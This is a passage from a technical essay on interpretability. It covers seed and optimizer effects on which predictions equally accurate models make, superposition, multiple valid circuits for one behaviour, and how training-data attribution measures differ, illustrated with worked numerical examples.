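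On three tabular datasets, varying the initial weights had the largest effect. It spread the accuracies more widely, so fewer networks came close to the best one, but those that did disagreed more than the networks in the other groups. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ambiguity reached about 50 percent among networks whose accuracy was typically around 86 percent. All of these networks were trained with a small penalty on squared weights, which did not remove their disagreement, although it would have brought both runs of the two-weight model to the same final weights.

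Apicella and colleagues also compared networks that gave the same answer for the same input. They used four feature attribution methods to measure how much the most important features overlapped. The overlap on the tabular data was generally lowest when the initial weights varied, while the source of randomness made less difference on the images. So a new seed can change the explanation a user receives even when the prediction stays the same.

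Some of this variation may come from the explanation methods. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examined a popular method that can itself involve random sampling, first varying the model's seed with the explainer fixed, then varying the explainer's seed with the model fixed. The model's seed generally caused more disagreement on two smaller datasets, and the explainer's seed generally caused more on two larger ones. Apicella and colleagues also caution that different attributions do not prove that two networks compute their answers differently.

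### Same error, different optimizer

Even with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, changing the optimizer can produce a different function. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast volatility, or how much prices fluctuate, for large American stocks. They combined four architectures with three optimizers, ran each combination with 13 seeds and tested the results on 564,795 held-out observations. They found no statistically significant difference in average error between 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations.

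Two forecasts can be equally wrong and still differ, as 9 and 11 do when the true value is 10. Cortesi and colleagues trained sets of networks, keeping the starting weights and batches the same within each set and changing only the optimizer. In 11 of 12 comparisons, predictions from different optimizers were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than predictions from repeated runs of either optimizer. The predictions from different optimizers differed by 5 to 17 percent of the typical forecast error, while the size of their errors differed by less than 0.7 percent of it.

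These differences affected decisions. Two networks with the same architecture led to trading strategies with nearly the same risk-adjusted returns before costs, but one strategy required about 55 percent more trading than the other.

Stock volatility is noisy, and a simple linear model had a lower average error than any of the networks, so we should expect many different functions to predict it equally well. Still, the result qualifies the evidence from Wilson that the optimizer matters little. That evidence concerned accuracy on new data, and models with similar average error can make quite different predictions on individual cases.

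### Language models

Language models trained with different random seeds also agree on most cases and disagree on some. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained one pretrained language model further on various tasks with five random seeds. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the resulting models were about 85 percent accurate, and their accuracy varied by only a fraction of a percentage point, but two models gave the same answer only 95 percent of the time. On other tasks agreement fell as low as 68 percent, but the models' accuracy also varied widely there.

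Training from scratch leaves more room for differences. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs of small language models, with up to 410 million parameters, and found that training mostly followed a similar course across seeds, apart from some outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of some of these models. Early in training, the models grew more alike as they learned how common each token is. When they began to use context, their predictions diverged, even though all the models were improving. Later the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest hardly did. Agreement was strongest on frequent words such as "the". On rare words, the models could differ more after training than before it.

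*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores among models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when only the initial weights varied, which suggests that scale alone may not remove the problem. However, these models are far smaller than leading commercial systems, and training one of those many times just to compare seeds would be extremely expensive.

### The seed as part of the explanation

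The random seed may therefore partly explain a prediction. In the two-weight example, we can calculate its contribution exactly. Without the training example, the weights would stay where they started, and the two models would predict 0 and 2 for the query $(1, 0)$. With the example, they predict 1 and 3, so it adds 1 to the prediction in both runs. A perfect account of what the data contributed would be the same for both models and would omit the starting weights, which are the only reason they differ. In deep networks, the contributions of the seed and the data are harder to separate because the seed can also change how much each training example matters.

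However, naming the seed explains little. Because of learning opacity, nobody can predict from a seed that the network will answer "keyboard". Retraining with different seeds can show how much the answer depends on chance. If 49 of 50 networks call the pen a keyboard, the cause is probably something they share, such as the photographs or the architecture. If only 3 do, the training data alone cannot explain why this network was one of them.

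The seed is only one of the choices that affect individual cases. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) distinguishes choices that developers make for a known effect, choices they make by convention, and arbitrary choices such as the seed, whose effects they discover only after training. Cortesi and colleagues note that studies in finance commonly default to a single optimizer, Adam. If a prediction depends on that default, convention is part of its explanation.

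How much this disagreement matters depends on how many inputs it affects. In several of the datasets that Apicella and colleagues studied, nearly every network gave the same answer on most inputs, and a small group of inputs accounted for most of the disagreement. The disagreement was more widespread on CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing pictures. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) suggests that an input on which good models disagree may be fundamentally "difficult". On this view, the seed only decides between answers that the data support almost equally. This is plausible, and it means that most predictions can be explained without mentioning the seed. But people tend to ask for explanations of surprising answers and mistakes, and models disagree more often in those cases.

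Developers can find contested cases by training an ensemble, a group of models that answer together. Lockfisch and colleagues tried ensembles of two, five and ten models that answered only when all members agreed and otherwise referred the case to a human expert. When these ensembles answered, they were right more often than single models, and in most combinations their answers were also more stable. However, they answered fewer cases, and every member had to be trained. Agreement shows that an answer does not depend on which of the sampled seeds was used, but it cannot reveal errors that all the models share, and such errors persisted in the chest X-rays.

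A defender of explanations can also reply that the seed is irrelevant, because an explanation of the deployed model is true of that model whatever other models would have done. The second two-weight model predicts 3 for the query $(1, 0)$ because its first weight is 3, and that explanation holds even though another model has a first weight of 1. In a related argument about fairness, Jain and colleagues say that a model from the Rashomon set is not arbitrary, because it serves the decision-maker's purpose as well as any other in the set, but they accept that relying on it may be unfair for other reasons.

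The reply is correct, but it limits what we can conclude from an explanation. A patient who asks why a model classified a scan as malignant probably wants to know about the scan or the disease. If half of the equally good models would have classified it as benign, an accurate list of the features that one model relied on is still a poor guide to either. Similarly, the three filters that Shah and colleagues found explain why one ResNet-50 answered "keyboard". That explanation holds for that network, but a network trained from another seed would have different filters in those positions, so anyone who wants to know why networks of this kind confuse pens with keyboards would have to examine several of them.

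## Why inspecting the inside of a network may not give one explanation

Even a single trained network may have several competing explanations for one answer. The three filters that Shah and colleagues switched off contributed to the "keyboard" answer, but switching off a different three might have corrected it equally well. In small networks and language models, researchers have found that quite different sets of components can account for the same answer. A single component also often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its role hard to describe.

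### Three features in two neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a metal clip. A network would be easiest to interpret if each feature had its own neuron. In a distributed representation, a feature instead corresponds to a pattern of values across several neurons, called a direction. Each neuron belongs to several of these patterns.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in tiny artificial networks. A version with two neurons and three features (keys, a clip and wood grain) is small enough to show in a table. Each feature adds its own pair of numbers to the neurons, one number per neuron. The three pairs are 120 degrees apart when plotted as directions.

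| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Recovered keys, clip, wood grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Clip | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Wood grain | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Keys and clip | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two neuron values by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. When the picture contains only keys, the total for keys is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the total for the clip is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes zero.

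Neither neuron has a single meaning, so researchers would call both polysemantic. Neuron 1's activation rises with keys and falls with a clip or wood grain. Neuron 2's activation rises with a clip, falls with wood grain and is unaffected by keys. If neuron 2 is at zero, the picture may contain only keys, a clip on a wooden desk, or none of these things.

The scheme fails when features occur together, as the last two rows show. If each feature independently appears in 1 percent of pictures, only about 1 percent of the pictures with any feature have more than one, so errors are rare. If each appears in half of all pictures, half of all pictures have two or more. Elhage and colleagues found that how often features occur also affects what a network learns to store. With five common features and room for two, their network stored only the two most important. When the features were rare, it stored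 more of them, with some interference. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

Superposition comes from having too few neurons for the features, but it can also occur in an overparameterized network. Such a network may have far more weights than it needs to fit its training photographs and still have fewer neurons than there are useful visual details. If superposition were the only problem, adding neurons should make networks easier to interpret.

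However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, a distinction made in the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Two features stored in two neurons as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are not in superposition, because they don't outnumber the neurons, but each neuron still responds to both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes research in which random starting weights led several features to share a neuron even though the layer had enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

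### Testing a circuit

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, researchers would still have to find out which ones produced a given answer. They represent the network as a graph whose nodes are components (single neurons or larger blocks) and whose connections carry numbers between them. A circuit is a part of this graph that links the input to the output and supposedly carries out one behavior.

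Researchers test a circuit by intervening on the network. They can run the circuit on its own, with every other component fixed at zero or at its average value, and see whether the behavior survives. They can also disable the circuit and see whether the behavior disappears. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, express the result of running it alone as a fraction. If $m$ is the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, then

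$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit alone}) - m(\text{all disabled})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all disabled})}.$$

If the margin is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything disabled and 4.6 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. Completeness is the same fraction measured with the circuit disabled and the rest of the model running, and it is close to 0 for a good circuit.

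Activation patching is a more precise intervention. Researchers run the model on an original input and an altered one, then copy a component's value from one run into the other. As Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the direction of copying determines what the test shows. The component was necessary if copying its value from the altered run spoils the original answer, and sufficient if copying its value from the original run into the altered run restores that answer.

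The value used to replace a neuron's activation can change the conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for reworded questions and for new ones. By the usual standards, the selected neurons appeared to be the part of the model responsible for recalling the capitals.

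But when Yavuz replaced the 12 values with values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, so there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city, even if the network needed them to answer.

### Many circuits for one behavior

More than one circuit in a network may explain the same behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations in networks small enough to test every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to describe the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average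 of about 536 consistent descriptions per circuit.

The same neuron can be described as two different logic gates. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if values above 0.5 count as "on", and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. Either description is acceptable if the descriptions of later neurons are consistent with it. There can also be more than one candidate for the whole algorithm. For example, exclusive or can be computed as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the network, and both matched it perfectly.

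They then trained networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer and counted the circuit interpretations of each. A circuit interpretation is a circuit together with a description of its neurons. The median count rose from 38 in the narrowest networks to 910,000 in the widest, and no network had exactly one. A single network can therefore have many good explanations, much like the many good models of one dataset that make up a Rashomon set.

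The explanations disagree less than these totals suggest. The widest networks have 40 connections instead of 10, which raises the number of candidate circuits (subsets of the connections) from about a thousand to about a trillion. Many of the circuits found are probably near copies of each other, and the OR and AND descriptions above fit a neuron that simply adds. Still, some of the explanations describe the same network as running different algorithms, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest would leave just one. They also ask whether a single explanation is needed, since one that predicts the network's behavior and lets people control it may be good enough.

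A language model has too many circuits to enumerate, but a group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. The experiment used two-step riddles, such as one that led from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 selected neurons from a run that asked only for the main character into a run on the riddle. Across three small language models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases, while copying 12 random neurons never did.

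The whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* riddle, subsets of four, seven or eight neurons were enough to flip the answer, depending on the model. Judging by the model's scores, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer in 3 of the 10 riddles that the full group flipped in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

The effects of the neurons roughly added up, which helps explain this result. Suppose a model prefers "Scar" by a margin of 3 and each of 12 neurons can reduce that margin by 1. Any of the 495 possible groups of four neurons can then flip the answer. If the margin is 6, a group needs seven neurons, so any two groups must overlap. Yavuz found separate subsets more often when the model was less confident, in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 and 4 of 13 with a larger one, although the cutoff was chosen after some of the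 results had been seen. When several groups can each flip the answer, a search for "the neurons that caused the answer" has no unique result, though a list of how much each neuron contributed could have one.

Larger searches have found even less overlap. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences such as "After Alice and Bob had lunch, Bob gave the bill to". They searched for a small part of the model that could do this task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Each search found a part that got every answer right with less than 4 percent of the model's connections. Of the 2,351 connections in the two parts combined, only 96 were in both. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every part.

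This does not show that the model contains 20 independent mechanisms. Removing either of the two parts from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46 percent, even though most of the other part was still in place. So neither could simply replace the other, and the few connections they share may matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues found three connections that were enough on their own to get 86.7 percent of the answers right. Removing any one of them from the full model changed almost nothing, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31 percent. But when they treated the two word orders in the test sentences as separate tasks, they found small circuits that included none of the three connections.

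Different circuits can also describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple task. After a sequence such as A B C D, the model is given A B C again and has to predict D. The circuits differed depending on how common the tokens were, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of token gave different circuits. This happened because the search removes connections one by one, and when several are redundant, small differences determine which ones stay. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks that used two separate rules.

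Other tasks are less uniform. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task. In more than half of the cases, a circuit found on one variant did not explain all the others. Results also depend on the size of the components that make up the circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components were similar from example to example, but disabling a circuit hurt performance on unrelated tasks about as much as on its own task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but varied between examples.

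### Small circuits in ordinary neurons

Many researchers concluded from polysemantic neurons that they needed better units than neurons. One popular alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. But Madsen and colleagues point to research in which autoencoders trained with different random seeds learned different features, so this method can describe the same layer in more than one way.

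Arora and colleagues found that ordinary neurons may work as well as autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had usually measured a layer's output, after the layer had mixed its neurons' values. Measuring the values before mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of scoring neurons closed the remaining gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. With about 200, faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect.

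They also traced how a version of this model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search found 257 important neurons. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. Changing a group's activity changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". A single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

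This is strong evidence that the inside of a language model is not impossible to interpret. An earlier study that used learned features instead of neurons found the same six groups in a different model, so the explanation does not depend entirely on the method. But selecting neurons by hand makes it easier to find the explanation one expects, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Finding a small circuit also does not rule out the existence of others.

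### Does size make networks harder to read?

Researchers have found no consistent relationship between the size of an image recognition network and how readable its neurons are. *Network Dissection* (2017) widened one layer from 256 to 768 units and found more units that detected recognizable concepts. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found that widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not significantly increase the number of different concepts detected.

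Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, trained two networks to recognize handwritten digits, one with 20 neurons in its last hidden layer and one with 2,048. Both reached 99.0 percent accuracy. Single neurons were harder to interpret in the wide network, but directions across many neurons corresponded to details that the narrow network did not seem to represent, such as a bar across a 7. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Frivolous Units*, found that as networks widen, the number of removable or redundant neurons usually grows faster than the total number of neurons. They also used a rough automatic measure to compare how easy neurons were to interpret in narrow and wide networks, and found differences but no consistent trend.

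The largest of these studies, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), used human judgment to test 767 units from nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. More than 1,900 people looked at example images for a unit and then guessed which of two other images would activate it more. When the examples were natural photographs, people guessed correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network. Network size and the amount of training data made no practical difference, though the newest designs did slightly worse than the oldest. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers made the choices harder.

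*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) changed how language models are trained by forcing most of their weights to be zero. The resulting models' circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar loss. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it both more capable and easier to interpret. However, the paper reports that this kind of training needs much more computing power, and that models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights are hard to keep interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studied single weights in such models without first choosing a behavior to explain.

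Steerling-8B, the language model with 8 billion parameters that Madsen and colleagues trained to be interpretable, is far larger. Just before the output, it splits the score of each possible token $y$ into contributions from concepts and a remainder:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{c} \text{contribution of concept } c + \text{remainder}.$$

The model uses this sum to choose its output, so the contributions are exact, and a user can change the output by strengthening or weakening a concept. Madsen and colleagues trained models of this kind with amounts of computation that differed by a factor of about 1,000. The drop in performance was small and did not grow with scale, and larger models scored better on measures of interpretability. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times more computation.

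This is a serious challenge to the idea that capable models have to be opaque, but it has drawbacks. The developers had to assemble a library of more than 33,000 concepts and label over 1 trillion tokens with it, and the extra module takes up 4 percent of the parameters. A concept's label may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender. Most importantly, the sum explains only the last step, not how the rest of the network arrived at the concepts. The developers do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

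### Whether overparameterization is the cause

Overparameterization probably increases the number of competing explanations, but it does not seem to be the main reason why neurons are hard to read. The best evidence for the increase comes from another experiment by Méloux and colleagues, who trained networks of the same size to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then leveled off. Networks trained on fewer gates had more spare capacity, which is a likely reason why they had more explanations.

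Size can also matter because, as Chen and colleagues argue, a deeper or wider network has so many possible circuits that some are bound to produce nearly the same result. A large network could therefore have many circuits for the same behavior even if the training data determined every weight.

Superposition comes from a shortage of neurons, and extra width made the sparse language models easier to interpret. The training objective matters more than the number of parameters, because ordinary training optimizes only for prediction and does not favor giving each feature its own neuron or each behavior its own circuit. Extra parameters allow solutions that are hard to interpret, but they also allow interpretable ones if training favors them. So far, the interpretable solutions cover either small models or, in the case of Steerling-8B, only the last step of a larger one.

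## What it means to attribute a prediction to training data

Training examples are easier to interpret than neurons, but the claim that a training photograph "led to" a prediction is still vague. It could mean that the model would have made a different prediction if it had been trained without the photograph, that training on the photograph changed the weights in a way that favored the prediction, or only that the photograph resembles the query. Different photographs may qualify under each meaning.

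### Behavior, change and training process

Researchers usually define influence as a counterfactual: how would the model behave if its training data had been different? Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating*, argue that this question has no definite answer until someone has made three choices. They are the behavior $B$ to measure, the change $P$ to make to the training data, and the training process $T$ that turns the changed data into a new model. Together they form a counterfactual specification, $S = (B, P, T)$. The influence of training example $k$ on query $q$ is then

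$$\text{influence}_S(k \to q) = \text{average of } \big[\, B_q(\theta'_k) - B_q(\theta) \,\big].$$

$\theta$ is the parameters of the actual model, trained on dataset $D$, and $\theta'_k$ is the parameters that $T$ produces after the change to example $k$. $B_q$ turns a model's parameters into a number describing what that model does on the query, such as its score for "keyboard". The average is over anything random, such as the seed.

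The model $f(x) = wx$ shows how much the choices matter. Trained on one example at input 2 (answer 6) and another at input 1 (answer 4), it predicts 16 for the query $x = 5$. Here $B$ is the prediction, $P$ is the removal of an example, and $T$ is complete retraining. Removing the example at 1 changes the prediction to 15, an influence of −1. Removing only the example at 2 changes it to 20, an influence of +4. A negative influence under removal means that the example raised the prediction.

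Now let $P$ be a 1 percent increase in an example's weight in the loss. The prediction falls by about 0.008 for the example at 2 and rises by the same amount for the example at 1, so the two examples matter equally by this measure, whereas removal made one four times as important as the other. Both calculations are exact, but they measure different changes. At the best fit, the two examples' loss gradients with respect to $w$ are equal in size and opposite in sign, and a slight reweighting measures only these gradients. Removing an example moves $w$ to the value that fits the remaining one.

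The choice of $B$ can also change the result. If the correct answer at 5 is 17 and $B$ is the squared error, removing either example increases the error, from 1 to 4 for one example and from 1 to 9 for the other. Both examples now count as helpful, although they move the prediction in opposite directions.

For language models, most attribution methods measure the loss on the output. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, object that the loss does not convey what an output means. They propose counting a training text as a contributor if the model would have made a different claim without it. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. A text would count if removing it changed the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if removing it only changed the answer to "3,475,000 meters",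 which is the same claim in different units.

Averaging over seeds requires many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 seeds to measure the effects of removing 50 training examples, one at a time, from the data of a small language model, which took 2,550 runs. An average can also hide a large effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained many models on a simple curve-fitting problem. Removing one example shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They argue that measures of influence should compare whole distributions of outcomes, not only their averages.

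Some systems collect new training data as they act. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that changing an early example also changes the data they collect later, so the specification has to include that effect.

### Five measures in the same terms

Most measures of influence differ mainly in the change they make to the data.

| Measure | Change to the data | Training process |
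|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | Remove one example | Retrain |
| Influence function | Reweight one example very slightly | Re-optimize near the current model |
| Group effect | Remove a set of examples | Retrain |
| Data Shapley value | Add one example to subsets of every size | Retrain on each subset |
| Datamodel | Keep any chosen subset | Retrain |

The leave-one-out effect is the simplest measure. Researchers usually calculate it as the actual model's score minus the score of a model retrained without the example, so a positive number means the example supports the prediction. Li and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. *STRIDE* (2026) treats the leave-one-out effect as a group effect for a group of one. An influence function, the formula Koh and Liang used, instead estimates the effect of slightly reweighting the example.

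Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, adapted a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. Let $V(S)$ be the score of a model trained on the subset $S$, and let $n$ be the number of training examples. The value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The numerator is the change in the score when example $i$ is added to the subset. The denominator is the number of subsets of that size, so every size carries equal weight. We get the same number if we add the examples one by one in some order, retrain after each addition, record the change in the score when example $i$ is added, and average that change over all orders.

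Ghorbani and Zou derive the formula from three conditions, which determine it up to a constant factor. An example that never changes the score gets a value of zero. Two examples that always change the score by the same amount get the same value. When a score is the sum of separate scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for those scores.

Data Shapley does not quite fit the formula of Li and colleagues, because it compares pairs of hypothetical models, and the actual model is only one among them. It also requires a great deal of computation, because each additional training example doubles the number of subsets. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, note that exact computation belongs to a class of extremely hard counting problems. In practice, researchers sample random orders or use approximations.

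A datamodel, introduced in *Datamodels* (2022), predicts what a model would output if trained on a chosen subset of the training data. It can therefore estimate the effect of a single example or a group of examples.

### Similar texts and influential texts

Many tools for tracing outputs look for similar text instead of measuring influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds word-for-word matches between a language model's answer and the 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about 4.5 seconds. A user can open a matching document and check a claim against it. But the model might have given the same answer without the matching documents, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as causes of the output.

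Worledge and colleagues distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an answer, from contributive attribution, which finds training data that influenced it. If a different model gave the same answer, the same sources would corroborate it, even if that model had never encountered them. Corroboration therefore cannot explain why a particular model gave an answer.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) asked a language model with 8 billion parameters to complete 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. For each fact, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences by shared words and, separately, by a gradient method that estimates influence. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each sentence they found and measured the change in the probability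 of the correct answer.

The word search put a sentence stating the fact among its top ten results for 77 percent of the facts, compared with 50 percent for the gradient method. But the gradient method's sentences raised the probability of the answer by 0.90 percent on average, compared with 0.41 percent for the word search's sentences and 0.52 percent for sentences already known to state the fact. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern when they searched the 365 million passages of the model's own training data.

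This test also specifies a change, one extra training step, and a starting point, the finished model. If the model already predicts a fact correctly, an extra step on a text stating that fact changes the prediction little, even if the model originally learned the fact from that text. So the experiment shows that stating a fact and changing a prediction are different properties of a text, but it doesn't show what the model would have predicted if it had been trained without the texts.

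Li and colleagues show that a similarity score equals an exact influence when the change is specified, rather artificially, as an update that raises the model's output for the training input, whatever that input's label. This explains why similarity fails to account for labels. A photograph of a pen labeled "pen" and the same photograph labeled "keyboard" are equally similar to the query, although training on them pushes the network in opposite directions.

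In a test on CIFAR-10, 20 percent of the training labels were made wrong. Among the 10 percent of the pictures that a similarity method ranked as most suspicious, 22 percent had wrong labels, hardly better than chance. The best method that used the labels reached 83 percent.

### Two copies and two halves

The measures differ most clearly when the effect of one training example depends on another. Suppose a language model correctly names the city where a woman works, and two training texts are relevant to its answer. In the first case, the texts are copies of an article that states the city, and either copy is enough. In the second case, one text names her employer and the other gives the employer's address, so the model needs both. The score is 1 if the model names the city and 0 if it does not, with the rest of the training data held fixed.

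| | Either text is enough | Both texts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither text | 0 | 0 |
| Score with the first text only | 1 | 0 |
| Score with the second text only | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both texts | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each text | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing both texts | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each text | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A text's leave-one-out effect is the difference between the score with both texts and the score with only the other text. Its Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over the two orders in which the texts can be added. With copies, the first text added raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. When the model needs both texts, the score stays at 0 until the second is added. Each text comes first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases.

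The leave-one-out effect correctly predicts the result of a single deletion. Deleting one copy of the article would not change the answer, but deleting the employer's address would. With copies, however, both effects are zero, and someone who sees only those zeros could conclude that neither text contributed to the answer. *Integrated Influence* (2025) attributes this problem to information that several examples share, which stays in the training data when one of them is removed. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, call near-zero effects a well-known shortcoming of the measure. When the model needs both texts, the effects add up to 2 although there is only one correct answer, so they are not shares of credit.

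Shapley values always add up to the total difference the data made, here 1, and they give credit to duplicates. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance*, work out the general case of $m$ interchangeable examples, any one of which is enough. Each has a leave-one-out effect of zero and a Shapley value of $1/m$ of the total. However, Shapley values don't show how to change the answer. To remove the woman's workplace from the model, a developer would have to delete both texts if they are duplicates but only one if the prediction needs both, and the Shapley values are the same in either case.

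Giving copies equal shares of the credit can also be unfair. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that someone who merely duplicates another person's data would receive half of the credit for it.

Measuring group effects as well as single effects would tell the two cases apart, but a large dataset has too many groups to test. Researchers therefore often estimate a group's effect by adding up its members' effects, a shortcut that *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) discusses. For the two texts, the sum is 0 in one case and 2 in the other, but the true group effect is 1 in both.

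The four scores at the top of the table contain all the information, and a perfect datamodel would reproduce them. A linear datamodel cannot do this because it gives each example only one coefficient. Its best fit to the four scores gives each text a coefficient of 1/2 in both cases, and only the constant term differs. Bai and Zhi conclude that an example's value depends on which other examples are present, so no single number can express it.

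Philosophers have faced the same difficulty with ordinary causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, consider an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No single vote changed the outcome, yet it would be odd to say that nobody's vote helped cause the victory. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

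By the same rule, each copy of the article has a responsibility of 1/2, because removing the other copy would make it decisive. When the model needs both texts, each has a responsibility of 1. This measure separates the two cases without giving zero to either copy. It may also be closer to how people judge. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, describes an experiment in which the measure predicted participants' judgments better than simple counterfactual dependence did. But degrees of responsibility, like leave-one-out effects, do not add up to the total.

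### Correct methods that disagree

Li and colleagues tested whether two attribution methods can rank the training data differently because they measure different things, rather than because at least one is inaccurate. Their main experiment used logistic regression, a simple classifier, on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. With a small penalty on the weights, this model has exactly one best setting, so the starting weights did not matter and the researchers could calculate the effects very precisely. They then repeated the comparisons on CIFAR-10 with a small neural network.

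They changed one part of the specification at a time and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A value of 0.41 means the two rankings put about 70 percent of pairs in the same order.

| Part changed | Rankings compared | Clothing pictures | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Loss; margin over the strongest wrong class | 0.75 | 0.94 |
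| Behavior | Loss; raw score of the correct class | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Change to the data | Removal; small extra weight | 0.91 | −0.05 |
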